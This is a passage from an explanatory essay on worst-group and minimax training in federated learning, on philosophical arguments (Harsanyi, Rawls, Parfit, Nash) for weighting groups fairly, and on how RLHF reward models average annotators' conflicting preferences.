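Pooling small contributors into larger groups can also provide enough data. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging*, adapted the method to millions of phones, where treating each phone as a group would give very loose guarantees. They group data by region or by the application in which people typed it. If each phone's data are a blend of these groups, its expected loss cannot exceed that of the worst group. But this assumption is strong. It implies, for instance, that everybody's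 messages come from the same distribution. A northern and a southern phone that both send messages about tea would violate it.

### Early results

The first experiments, from 2019 and 2021, used models that are tiny by today's standards, but they are still useful because they report every group's result. The table compares ordinary training on the pool with worst-group training. The language results are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

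| Task | Group | Pooled training | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income (accuracy) | Doctorate holders | 69.6% | 71.5% |
| | Everyone else | 82.2% | 80.2% |
| Predicting words (perplexity) | Documents | 97.0 | 86.3 |
| | Film dialogue | 62.5 | 78.5 |
| Spanish phone keyboard (perplexity) | Argentina | 56.0 | 53.4 |
| | Latin America | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| | United States | 44.2 | 52.2 |

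The first two tasks come from Mohri and colleagues. On the Adult dataset, the model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Worst-group training raised accuracy for doctorate holders by about two percentage points and lowered it by about the same amount for everyone else. Overall accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.1%. Since doctorate holders are just over 1% of the data, the model misclassified roughly 80 more people for each additional doctorate holder it classified correctly.

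In a dataset about income, the model served doctorate holders worst because their incomes were harder to predict from the available information, though they are hardly a disadvantaged group. A high loss is evidence that a model predicts badly for a group, but not that the group is poor, powerless or mistreated. Developers who want to help a disadvantaged group have to check separately that it is the one with the high loss.

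The keyboard results come from a live test by Ro and colleagues, who emphasise that results improved for Argentine Spanish, the hardest of the three varieties by perplexity. But Latin American Spanish became the new worst case, and the highest of the three perplexities rose from 56.0 to 60.6. By the minimax standard, the keyboard did worse than with plain averaging.

The same test also measured how often the model predicted the next word correctly. With plain averaging, this accuracy was 11.9% for Argentina, 11.3% for Latin America and 10.5% for the United States. Argentina was therefore the best-served group by accuracy, although it was the worst-served by perplexity. Worst-group training raised Argentina's accuracy to 12.3% and lowered that of the United States to 9.6%. A developer who measured service by accuracy would have tried to improve the model for the United States instead, because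 its accuracy was the lowest under plain averaging.

Improving results for the worst-served group does not always make them worse for other groups. In a test with three kinds of clothing, Mohri and colleagues found that accuracy on shirts, the hardest kind, rose from 71.2% to 74.5%, and average accuracy also rose slightly. The results varied by several points between runs, so the improvement is uncertain.

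Sagawa and colleagues provide stronger evidence. They pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that most waterbirds appeared over water and most landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed waterbirds on land. A model that relies on the background can do well on average, but it fails on the exceptions. They also trained models to tell blond hair from dark in photographs of celebrities, where blond men were the rare group.

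At first, the method barely helped with the celebrity pictures. Large neural networks can memorise nearly every training example, which brings every group's training loss close to zero. The weights λ then make little difference, because any weighted mixture of the losses is also close to zero. The networks still failed on new pictures from the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore stopped training before the networks had memorised the examples. Compared with ordinary full training, early-stopped worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0% to 86.0% for birds and from 41.1% to 88.3% for hair. Average accuracy fell only from 97.3% to 93.2% for birds and from 94.8% to 91.8% for hair.

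The small trade-off makes sense because the groups agree on the right answers. One model can recognise a waterbird on any background, and worst-group training pushes it to learn how. When groups disagree about the right answer, as with "tea at six", the method can only divide the losses differently among them.

### Newer versions

Much of the later work deals with conditions that the original method ignored. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FedeRage*, point out that agnostic federated learning assumes a server that can reach every contributor and set their weights. In practice, the server may not even know how often each phone takes part. They prove that a server which simply averages whatever arrives minimises a loss in which each contributor's weight is proportional to how often they take part. In their example, three of five contributors take part with probability 0.3 and two with probability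 0.05, so the frequent three have 90% of the weight.

Their own method gives extra weight to the cases with the highest losses in each contributor's training. It uses conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst share α of cases. If α is a tenth, no case can count for more than ten times its original weight. This helps people who take part rarely and whose data the model handles badly. The method improved accuracy and fairness on three benchmarks. It can't help people who never take part, because their data has no weight to increase.

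Training can also apply different weights from the ones developers specify. Sharma, Panda and Joshi (2023), in *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity*, show that this happens when contributors take different numbers of training steps between exchanges with the server. If two contributors have equal stated weights but one takes two steps and the other takes five, their effective weights are 2/7 and 5/7. Dividing each update by its number of steps corrects the problem. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) notes that when several groups are about equally badly off, noise in the estimated losses can change which one looks worst from one round to the next, so training may oscillate.

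The objective has also spread beyond federated learning. *Adaptive Sampling and Clipping for Private Worst-Case Group Optimization* (2026) combines it with privacy protection, and MaxMin-RLHF applies it to training from human preferences. *A Unified Framework for Fair and Personalized Decentralized Learning under Communication Constraints* (2026) allows each contributor a different model, which could solve the tea problem when the phone has a record of where its user lives. Even with separate models, allowing all possible weights means training for the worst-off contributor. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains language models to reason and groups prompts by difficulty, so its worst-served group is a set of hard problems rather than people.

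### Scoring contributors by the worst-served group

An evaluator can also use the worst-served group as a yardstick for contributors. In the earlier example about the joke on religion, A1 and A2 answer 1, B answers 0, and the model predicts the mean answer of whoever takes part. Let the utility be the smaller of the two camps' utilities, where

U_yes(p) = 1 − (1 − p)² and U_no(p) = 1 − p².

The coalitions now score as follows:

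- nobody predicts 1/2 and gets 0.75
- B alone predicts 0 and gets 0, because it fails the yes camp completely
- one A alone, or both As, predict 1 and get 0, because they fail the no camp
- one A with B predicts 1/2 and gets 0.75
- all three predict 2/3 and get 0.556, the no camp's utility

Utility falls by 0.75 if B arrives first, rises by 0.75 if B arrives second, and rises by 0.556 if B arrives last. B's Shapley value is the average of these changes, 0.185. The total change from nobody to everybody is 0.556 − 0.75 = −0.194, which leaves −0.190 for each A. When everyone in the validation set said yes, B scored −0.370 and each A scored 0.255, so the signs have reversed.

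No single validation set could produce these Shapley values, because each coalition is tested on the camp it serves worst rather than on the same fixed mixture. B alone is tested on the yes camp, while A1 and A2 are tested on the no camp. The leave-one-out scores, however, are 0.556 for B and −0.194 for each A, exactly the scores from a validation set in which everyone says no.

There is still a reference, but it has moved to the camp that the current majority neglects. The scores still don't measure care or sincerity, since someone who answered 0 out of malice would score as high as B.

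The scores also give people a reason to claim that they belong to the camp with the fewest contributors, since doing so could earn them a high score. And the result depends on the evaluator recognising the two camps. If the evaluator instead groups the validation data by age, and two thirds of each age group say yes, both age groups have the same utility. B's Shapley value is then −0.074, the same as with an ordinary validation set in which two thirds said yes.

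### Who draws the groups and sets the limits

The same problem arises in training. Suppose the developers of the phone assistant group the examples by handset maker, and each maker's phones supply 80% "drink" and 20% "meal". The answer "drink" then has a loss of 0.2 in every group, so it is the better definite answer by the minimax standard, and no group's loss reveals that the northerners are poorly served. Mohri and colleagues suggest forming groups by clustering similar contributors, by native language or by application, and each choice protects different people.

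The limits on λ matter just as much. In the proposition about the unanimous and the divided group, suppose the developers allow the divided group a weight of at most c. The agnostic model then predicts 1 − c/2, which is 1/2 (the minimax answer) when c = 1, 3/4 (the pooled model's answer) when c = 1/2, and 0.9 when c = 0.2. By choosing c, a developer could obtain any prediction from 1/2 to 1 and accurately call the result agnostic.

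These choices are at least explicit. Contributors can see a published list of groups and limits and dispute it using sales figures or a census, whereas the weights in a pool depend on whose phones happened to be charging. Developers can avoid setting limits on λ by using the full simplex, which allows every mixture of the groups, but they still have to choose the groups, and even an implausible mixture could then determine the model. Mohri and colleagues also describe a compromise that penalises unlikely weights, but developers would then have to say how likely each mixture is.

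### Biased labels and absent groups

Treating groups equally during training does not correct bias in the data. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts salaries. If employers have consistently underpaid women, the records will contain lower salaries for women than for men with the same education. A model can achieve a low loss for both sexes by predicting those salaries accurately, and so reproduce the discrimination. They call their standard "good-intent fairness" and say that it deals only with bias from the training procedure. That describes its scope accurately, but the name could mislead someone who expects it to cover bias in the labels.

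People who belong to none of the groups get no protection either. If all the contributors live in the south, every mixture of their data contains only "drink". The agnostic model gives that answer, has a worst-group loss of zero, and is wrong for every northerner who later buys the phone. Mohri and colleagues extend their bound to such cases by adding a term for the distance between the new users' distribution and the nearest mixture in Λ. For the northerners, that distance is at its maximum and the bound exceeds the highest possible loss, so it guarantees nothing.

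Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, widen the set of possible users. They define a ball around each contributor's data, containing all distributions within a chosen Wasserstein distance, which can be larger for a contributor with few records. They then train for the worst mixture of distributions from these balls. They prove that, with suitable radii, the set of such mixtures contains the users' true distribution with high probability, if that distribution is a mixture of the contributors' true distributions.

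This protects against samples that misrepresent the contributors, which is a different problem from missing contributors. Recruiting some northerners would cover absent people more effectively than choosing much larger balls. A ball that stretched from "drink" to "meal" would also contain many distributions that describe nobody. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such broad sets can make a model overly pessimistic, because it is trained for implausible worst cases.

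### When a noisy or divided group dictates the result

Like other methods that favour contributors with high losses, worst-group training also boosts bad labels, and a careless or malicious group could end up determining the model. Zhang, Mares De La Cruz and Wang (2025), in *FedTilt*, use a family of objectives that lie between the average and the maximum. For losses L₁ to L_n, the tilted loss is

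(1/t) ln[(1/n) Σₖ exp(t Lₖ)].

As t approaches 0, the tilted loss approaches the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss. For the pooled model's two losses above, 0.288 and 0.837, the average is 0.562. The tilted loss is 0.600 at t = 1 and 0.768 at t = 10. A negative t gives more weight to the smallest losses and so ignores outliers. FedTilt uses separate tilts at different levels, such as classes of data and individual examples, but Zhang and colleagues conclude that no setting gives both the best fairness and the best robustness. The formula doesn't distinguish a neglected group from a corrupted one, so when developers choose t, they have to decide whether it is worse to neglect a group or to learn from corrupted data.

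Subtracting the part of a loss that no model could avoid offers a more principled answer. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, define a model's regret on a group as

Rₖ(h) = Lₖ(h) − min_{h′} Lₖ(h′),

the loss above the best that any available model could achieve for that group. They then choose the model whose largest regret is as small as possible.

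With squared error instead, a prediction p has a loss of (1 − p)² in the unanimous group and (p − 1/2)² + 1/4 in the divided group. No prediction can remove the 1/4, so the regrets are (1 − p)² and (p − 1/2)².

| Objective | Prediction | Loss, unanimous | Loss, divided | Regret, unanimous | Regret, divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax loss | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Minimax regret | 3/4 | 0.0625 | 0.3125 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |

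Minimax loss gives the divided group its ideal prediction, so only the unanimous group gets a prediction that differs from its ideal. Minimax regret puts the prediction halfway between the two ideals, but this depends on the loss function. With log loss, the minimax-regret prediction is 4/5.

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example where regret seems to choose badly. Three models have these losses on two groups: 0 and 1 for the first, 0.5 and 0.9 for the second, and slightly more than 0.5 and 0.4 for the third. Minimax loss picks the third model. Minimax regret picks the second, because its largest regret is 0.5 and the third model's regret on the first group is slightly higher. Choosing the second model over the third therefore lowers the first group's loss very slightly but raises the second group's loss by 0.5. This happens because regret for the first group is measured against the first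 model, which is perfect for that group but useless for the other, and no acceptable compromise can come close to its loss of 0. Regret is therefore most persuasive when a shared model could reasonably reduce the gap between a group's loss and its best loss.

*Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Erraji, Perrot and Bellet, 2026) compares each contributor's loss with the lowest loss they could achieve using only their own data. The difference is the loss gap, and the paper's method, EAGLE, penalises unequal gaps. In a simulation with three contributors, EAGLE kept the gaps more even than agnostic training, which favoured the two whose cases were hard to tell apart and raised the loss of the one whose cases were easy to tell apart.

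Their tests on real images are less decisive. With handwritten characters spread very unevenly over ten contributors, the largest loss gap was 0.152 for agnostic training, 0.106 for plain averaging and 0.073 for a moderate version of EAGLE. But the standard deviations between runs were larger than these averages, so the ranking could be partly due to chance.

The experiments give clearer evidence that equalising gaps can do harm. On digits of varying legibility, all five contributors did better with the shared model from plain averaging than they could alone. When Erraji and colleagues set EAGLE's penalty very high, the gaps became almost equal, but all five did worse than they could alone. Minimising the largest gap would have avoided this result, because the largest gap was smaller under plain averaging. Equalising gaps is thus a separate aim from helping the worst-off. Erraji and colleagues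 warn against setting the penalty too high.

Calculating regret also requires each group's best achievable loss, and small groups have too little data to estimate it well. Erraji and colleagues train a separate model for each contributor and test it on held-out data, which works only if the contributor has enough examples. Contributors might also cheat by reporting a lower best loss, which makes their gap look larger, because EAGLE gives more weight to contributors with larger gaps.

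The hardest problem is deciding which losses count as unavoidable. The divided group's loss of 1/4 may come from noise, such as annotators who answer differently each time. Subtracting it is then sensible, since no model could do better. But the group may instead consist of one camp that always answers 1 and another that always answers 0. The best single prediction for the whole group is still 1/2, and the regret calculation still subtracts 1/4, although a model made for either camp alone would have no loss. If the developers treat the camps as separate groups, the regrets are (1 − p)² for the first camp and p² for the second, and minimax regret gives a prediction of 1/2, as minimax loss does. To choose between 3/4 and 1/2, the developers need to know whether the same people would give the same answers if asked again.

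## Which weighting of groups is fair

Even if the developers ask everyone again and get the same answers, they still have to decide how much each camp's answer should count. In the example of the joke about a religion, suppose two thirds of the assistant's users want it to write the joke and one third want it to refuse. The model's output is a number p, where 1 is the full joke, 0 is a refusal, and values in between are milder jokes. A person's loss is the squared distance between p and the answer they want, so it is (1 − p)² for the majority and p² for the minority.

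If the majority's answer has weight λ and the minority's has weight 1 − λ, training minimises λ(1 − p)² + (1 − λ)p², which is smallest at p = λ, so the assistant's behaviour depends entirely on λ. Philosophers and economists have argued since the 1950s about how to weigh people's conflicting interests, and their arguments lead to different values of λ.

### Counting every person equally

The economist John Harsanyi proposed in the 1950s that a moral judgement is a choice made without knowing whose place one will occupy. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, restated the argument in a review of *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls's book of 1971. It has three premises:

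1. To judge an arrangement morally, you should imagine having the same chance, 1/n, of being each of the n people in the society, with that person's circumstances and tastes.
2. A rational person in that situation chooses the option with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how much an outcome matters to the person who gets it.
3. Different people's utilities can be compared.

Your expected utility is then (1/n) Σᵢ Uᵢ, the average over everyone, so the best arrangement is the one with the highest average. If losses measure lost utility, each group's weight is its share of the population, and λ is 2/3. The average loss is 0.222, the lowest possible, but each member of the minority has a loss of 0.444, four times the majority's 0.111.

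Rawls objected to the first premise because people who know nothing about their society have no evidence that their chances are equal. Harsanyi replied that the equal chances can also express the moral principle that everyone's interests start with the same weight. Many people would accept that principle, but the argument then assumes equal weighting rather than deriving it.

Harsanyi also proved a theorem that doesn't use imagined chances. As *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* explains, it assumes that moral evaluation depends only on individuals' evaluations, and that both kinds of evaluation satisfy the usual axioms for rational choice under risk. One prospect is then morally better than another if and only if its sum of individuals' utilities is higher. But *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* points out that the original theorem allows some people's utilities to count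 for more than others'. The theorem therefore supports adding up weighted utilities but doesn't determine the weights.

The third premise is the hardest to apply. Harsanyi says that to judge whether a dormitory's diet should be rich in fish, we have to consider how much the students like fish, not how much we do. He argues that the same psychological laws govern everyone, so I would have your preferences if I had your biology and life history. Comparing my utility with yours then means comparing my own utility in two situations, one of them hypothetical. Rawls found this incoherent, because an expected utility normally reflects one person's aims, while here every outcome is valued according to someone else's aims. Even if Harsanyi is right about what such comparisons mean, a developer who has only yes-or-no labels cannot make them.

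Averaging also leaves out who bears a risk. Suppose the two camps were equally large and the assistant could only write the joke or refuse. Always writing it would have the same average loss as tossing a coin to decide, but many people would find the coin fairer. Grant, Kajii and colleagues discuss this type of objection, along with Harsanyi's reply that life is already a "great lottery".

### Protecting the worst off

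Rawls also asked what people would choose if they did not know their own place. In his "original position", they choose the basic principles for their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, their talents or even what they value. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Fair principles are those that people would agree to in this position.
2. They have no evidence about how likely they are to end up in any particular place.
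3. They can secure an acceptable minimum, and they care little about gains above it.
4. Other principles might leave them with something intolerable, such as serfdom.
5. Under these conditions, it is rational to choose the option whose worst outcome is best. (This is the maximin rule, the counterpart for gains of minimising the largest loss.)

The result is the difference principle, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Basic liberties come first, and nobody may trade them for wealth. If we measure advantage by loss, the same reasoning gives λ = 1/2 in the joke example, where both camps have a loss of 0.25. Compared with counting people equally, the minority's loss falls by 0.194, while the average loss rises by only 0.028.

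Harsanyi attacked the last premise. He argued that someone who followed the maximin rule would turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a poor one in New York, because the flight to Chicago might crash. Rawls had already said that the rule is unsuitable for most decisions, so this example does not refute him. His moral examples are more troubling. In one of them, two patients have pneumonia, but there is only enough antibiotic to treat one. The first patient is otherwise healthy, while the second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle would require giving the drug to the second patient.

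Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, replied that the principle of justice and the rule for choice under uncertainty are "two very different things", and gave reasons for the principle that do not rely on the rule. He wrote about the patients, in a line that Harsanyi quotes, that "Maximin is a macro not a micro principle". Harsanyi called this defence "singularly inept". He argued that a health service faces the same choice for hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked at what number of people the principles of morality are supposed to change.

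Harsanyi's reply succeeds if "macro" refers to the number of people. But Rawls could also mean that his principle is for institutions that shape whole lives, which would exclude a hospital however many people it treats. On that reading, the principle doesn't directly apply to most machine-learning models either.

Rawls considered extreme trade-offs in the book, such as the better off giving up a billion dollars to save the worst off a penny. He answered that they do not arise in practice because, in a society with equal liberties and open careers, better prospects for the fortunate also improve those of the worst off, up to a point. This does not hold in the joke example, where any change in p between 0 and 1 that helps one camp hurts the other. If the majority were 99% of users, protecting the worst-off camp would still mean p = 1/2, and the average loss would be 0.25 instead of 0.0099.

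In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about moral ideals, not about a technical point of decision theory. Harsanyi used equal chances to express impersonality, while Rawls wanted to represent autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality. If Moehler is right, better probability theory won't settle whether λ should be 2/3 or 1/2.

### Giving the worse off extra weight

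The philosopher Derek Parfit described a position between these two, which he called the priority view:

1. A benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it.
2. What counts is how well off that person is in absolute terms, not in comparison with others.
3. Benefits to better-off people still count, and large enough ones can outweigh a benefit to somebody worse off.

Parfit explains the second premise with an analogy. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, but they would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

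One way to apply the view to the joke is to raise each loss to a power k greater than 1 before averaging, so that large losses count for more than their size. The best prediction then satisfies

p / (1 − p) = 2^(1/(2k − 1)).

With k = 2, p is 0.558, the majority's loss is 0.196 and the minority's is 0.311. As k approaches 1, p approaches 2/3, and as k grows, p approaches 1/2. Parfit offers no formula for the right amount of priority and says we have to use our judgement. Two developers who both accept the view could therefore choose quite different weights.

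The second premise has an advantage over valuing equality for its own sake. In one of the federated learning experiments described earlier, a strong penalty on unequal loss gaps made the gaps almost equal, but every contributor did worse than they could have done alone. Somebody who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to say that this result was better in one respect. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. The priority view avoids it because, on that view, a result is better in some respect only if somebody benefits, and nobody benefited here.

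The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve challenged the first premise in 2009. Suppose one person will develop either a mild or a severe disability, with equal probability, and must choose now between a treatment that helps only with the mild one and another that helps only with the severe one. If both treatments have the same expected benefit, the person may reasonably be indifferent. On the priority view, a stranger choosing for them should prefer the treatment for the severe disability, even though nobody else's interests are at stake. Otsuka and Voorhoeve concluded that the worse off have a special claim only when people's interests conflict, and that the priority view leaves this out. Parfit responded in *Another Defence of the Priority View*. The objection matters less for a shared model, since its users have conflicting interests.

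### Equal groups and bargaining

A developer could also weight each group equally, on the grounds that the groups are parties to the project and so have equal standing whatever their size. This also gives λ = 1/2 for the joke, but the rule differs from protecting the worst off. In the earlier case of a unanimous and a divided group, equal weights gave a prediction of 3/4 and the minimax objective gave 1/2.

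The first of these grounds is plausible for a federation of hospitals that have signed an agreement, but less so for two camps of users. With equal group weights, each person in the smaller camp counts twice as much as each person in the larger one. The weights also depend on how people are divided into groups. λ would fall to 1/3 if the camp that wants a refusal registered as two groups, perhaps by denomination, even if nobody changed their mind.

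Bargaining theory also treats two sides as equals, but asks what each could get without the other. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gave each side a utility of zero if they fail to cooperate, and imposed three conditions on the agreement:

1. No other available agreement would be better for both sides.
2. If the situation is symmetrical, both sides gain equally. (Nash justified this by assuming equal bargaining skill.)
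3. Removing options that the two would not have chosen does not change the agreement.

Nash proved that only one agreement satisfies these conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two gains. In his example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The two gains can't be compared because Nash's utilities have no common unit. Doubling all of Jack's numbers would leave the agreement unchanged.

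If the two camps are the bargainers and each would have a loss of 1 without an agreement, their gains are 1 − (1 − p)² and 1 − p², and the product of these gains is largest at p = 1/2. If the majority could instead fall back on an older model with a loss of 0.25, while the minority would still have a loss of 1, the product would be largest at p = 0.728, which gives the majority more than its share of the population. The majority gains influence because it needs an agreement less.

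The third condition can also be disputed. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different solution from different axioms. Their solution gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. With the majority's better fallback, this gives p = 0.709.

Rawls's deeper objection was that dividing things according to people's power to threaten one another is not a conception of justice at all. He cited the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite's example of two neighbours, Matthew, who plays the trumpet, and Luke, who plays the piano. If they can't take turns, Matthew would rather they both play than neither, while Luke would prefer silence. Braithwaite's analysis gives Matthew 26 evenings of playing to Luke's 17, because Matthew can threaten to play anyway. The bargain is fair only if the starting point is fair, and Nash's conditions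 do not ensure that.

### Weighting by contribution

Another argument is that people who contribute more to a shared model should have more say in what it does, and that contribution scores measure how much each person contributed. If the scores depend on the contested reference, this argument is circular, because the weights determine the scores that are supposed to justify them.

Using positive Shapley values as new weights can leave one side with no weight at all, as the earlier example shows. A1 and A2 answer 1, B answers 0, and the evaluator scores all three on validation data made up of their own answers. If every person counts equally at first, A1 and A2 score 0.051 and B scores −0.074, so B's answer gets no weight and λ becomes 1. If the two sides count equally at first, A1 and A2 score −0.051 and B scores 0.074, so λ becomes 0. Repeating the procedure changes neither result, because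 each new validation set again favours the people whose answers it contains.

An evaluator can avoid this circularity by measuring contributions differently, such as by hours worked or number of examples. In the tea example, counting examples would let ten heavy phone users outvote 40 light ones. The evaluator could instead score contributors only on cases where the groups agree, which would reward care without favouring any group. But neither measure justifies giving diligent contributors more influence over everyone else's answers rather than, perhaps, higher pay.

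The table shows what each weighting would mean for the joke.

| Weighting | Prediction | Loss, each person in the majority | Loss, each person in the minority | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every person equally | 0.667 | 0.111 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| Priority, with k = 2 | 0.558 | 0.196 | 0.311 | 0.234 |
| Worst off first, equal groups, or Nash with equal fallbacks | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
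| Nash, with a better fallback for the majority | 0.728 | 0.074 | 0.530 | 0.226 |
| Contribution, starting from equal persons | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.333 |
| Contribution, starting from equal sides | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.667 |

### Where the analogy with machine learning breaks

A loss measures only how far a model's answer is from the one somebody wanted, but these calculations treat it as a measure of how badly off a person is. Rawls was concerned with people's prospects over their whole lives, measured by things like liberties, opportunities and income, and with the basic institutions that shape those prospects. Parfit also meant people with worse lives when he wrote about the worse off.

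Giving extra weight to the worse off could favour the majority. If the people who want the joke are much poorer than those who don't, and the developers therefore count each of them twice, λ is 4/5, higher than with equal counting. Rawls's reasoning better fits a model that decides who gets a loan or medical treatment, because those decisions affect people's life prospects more directly, but its developers would still need to know more about people's lives than they can learn from the losses.

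Losses may not be comparable between groups either. The squared loss assumes that a believer who gets the full joke suffers as much as someone else who is refused it. If the same distance from the preferred answer matters twice as much to the believer, equal counting gives p = 1/2 instead of 2/3, and protecting the worst off gives 0.414 instead of 1/2. Nash's solution with equal fallbacks stays at 1/2, because it doesn't compare utilities between people. We can't tell from the labels which assumption is right, because they record which answer people want but not how much they care.

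Harsanyi conceded that maximin has practical uses, for example in studies of income tax, because it depends less on detailed comparisons between people and only requires identifying the worst off. Even identifying the worst off can be difficult with a model. In the keyboard test described earlier, Argentina was the worst-served region by one measure and the best-served by another.

Finally, Harsanyi's n is the number of people, while the usual training formula uses the number of examples. The two agree only if everyone who will be affected supplies the same number of examples. A developer cannot use Harsanyi's argument to defend the sample-weighted pool without correcting for heavy users and for people who supplied no data.

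### If some moral views are correct

The discussion so far has covered how to combine people's answers and has left open whether those answers are right. Metaethics studies what moral judgements are, including whether they can be right at all. Moral realists hold that some are true regardless of what anyone thinks. If they are correct, a reference drawn from opinion may be wrong even with perfect sampling, whatever the weights. A careful survey in a slaveholding society might have found broad approval of slavery, and a model trained on the results could have had a very low loss.

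Under realism, the evaluator may still be mistaken about the moral truth, and other people's answers may be evidence of it. If 101 people judge a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time. If answers are treated as evidence, the weights should reflect how reliable people are rather than how many they are or how badly off they are. But nobody can measure moral reliability without already knowing some moral answers. Estimating it from agreement, as the competence models described earlier do, would again favour the majority.

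A realist can also believe that writing the joke is perfectly acceptable and still think that a shared assistant should, in fairness, make a concession to people who object. The arguments for different weights are about that concession, so knowing the right answer about the joke wouldn't necessarily settle the right value of λ.

If no moral view is correct, neither a group's answers nor the evaluator's can have special standing on the grounds that they are true. This removes one reason for preferring a particular reference, but it does not show that all groups should count equally. "Every group deserves equal weight" is itself a moral claim, so it would be no truer than its rivals. People could still want a fair compromise, or an assistant they can all live with, and they could still criticise views that rest on factual mistakes. If moral truth were instead relative to each group, each group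 would be right by its own standards, but the developers would still have to choose a single reference distribution p for everyone.

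## How preference training averages groups together

Training a language model on human preferences sets such a reference even if nobody chooses one deliberately. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which has three steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on examples of good answers, which gives them a starting model, π₀.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model r that gives higher scores to the answers people prefer.
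3. The developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, subject to a penalty for moving too far from π₀.

The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns scores into choices:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean that either answer is equally likely to win, and a difference of 1 gives the better answer a 73% chance.

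The formula has a single r for everyone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, worked out what happens when the annotators belong to groups with different preferences. If group u supplies a share λᵤ of the comparisons and prefers a to b with probability Pᵤ, the fitted model approximates

P(a preferred to b) ≈ Σᵤ λᵤ Pᵤ(a preferred to b).

The mixture weights λᵤ depend on whom the developers recruited and how many comparisons each person made. Coyne distinguishes a representative pool of annotators, which roughly matches the population, from a diverse one, which may overrepresent small groups so that someone notices harms others would miss. A pooled reward model turns either kind of recruitment into weights on people's preferences.

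### How a majority view becomes the only answer

Suppose again that two thirds of people want the assistant to write the joke about a religion and one third want it to refuse. The pooled reward model scores the joke ln 2, or about 0.69, higher than the refusal. That gap corresponds to a two-thirds chance of the joke winning a comparison, so the reward model preserves the proportions at this stage.

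The third step doesn't generally preserve these proportions. If β is the strength of the penalty, the best model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β), where π₀(a) is the answer's probability under the starting model and r(a) is its reward. If the starting model is equally likely to write the joke or refuse, the odds of writing it become 2^(1/β) to 1, which is 2 to 1 for β = 1 and 1,024 to 1 for β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the model refuses, as one third of the people prefer, about once in a thousand requests.

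The effect grows when people disagree about several things at once. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives an example in which 60% of annotators prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats. It points out that a user in that minority may also be in the minority on formality and detail. If three preferences are independent and each splits 60 to 40, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 21.6% of users.

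### Why the choice of candidate answers matters

With three or more possible answers, a single set of scores usually can't reproduce the weighted average exactly. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved that the pooled reward model then ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that here scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. Their proof assumes unlimited data, that every pair is equally likely to be compared, and that the reward model can give any answer any score.

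Suppose 60 annotators rank a full joke first, a mild joke second and a refusal last. Another 40 rank the mild joke first, the refusal second and the full joke last.

| Answer | Wins against the full joke | Wins against the mild joke | Wins against the refusal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full joke | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Mild joke | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Refusal | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

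The mild joke gets the highest reward, although most annotators prefer the full joke. If the developers leave refusals out of the comparisons, the full joke wins by 60 to 40. Including refusals therefore changes which joke wins, even though nobody ranks a refusal first, so whoever picks the candidate answers helps set the reference.

The Borda count can also reward dishonesty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. Suppose the 40 like the refusal best and the mild joke second. If they say so, the averages are 60% for the full joke, 50% for the mild one and 40% for the refusal, so the answer they like least wins. If they pretend to like the mild joke best, the averages match the table above and they get their second choice. The majority could retaliate by ranking the mild joke last, which would make the full joke win again, but then neither side's data would record its real preferences.

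Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from mostly wealthy users, who would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from seeing the information and 20% gain 20 units. Mentioning the grant gives an average gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons favour leaving it out. The researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and they do not conclude that intense preferences should always prevail.

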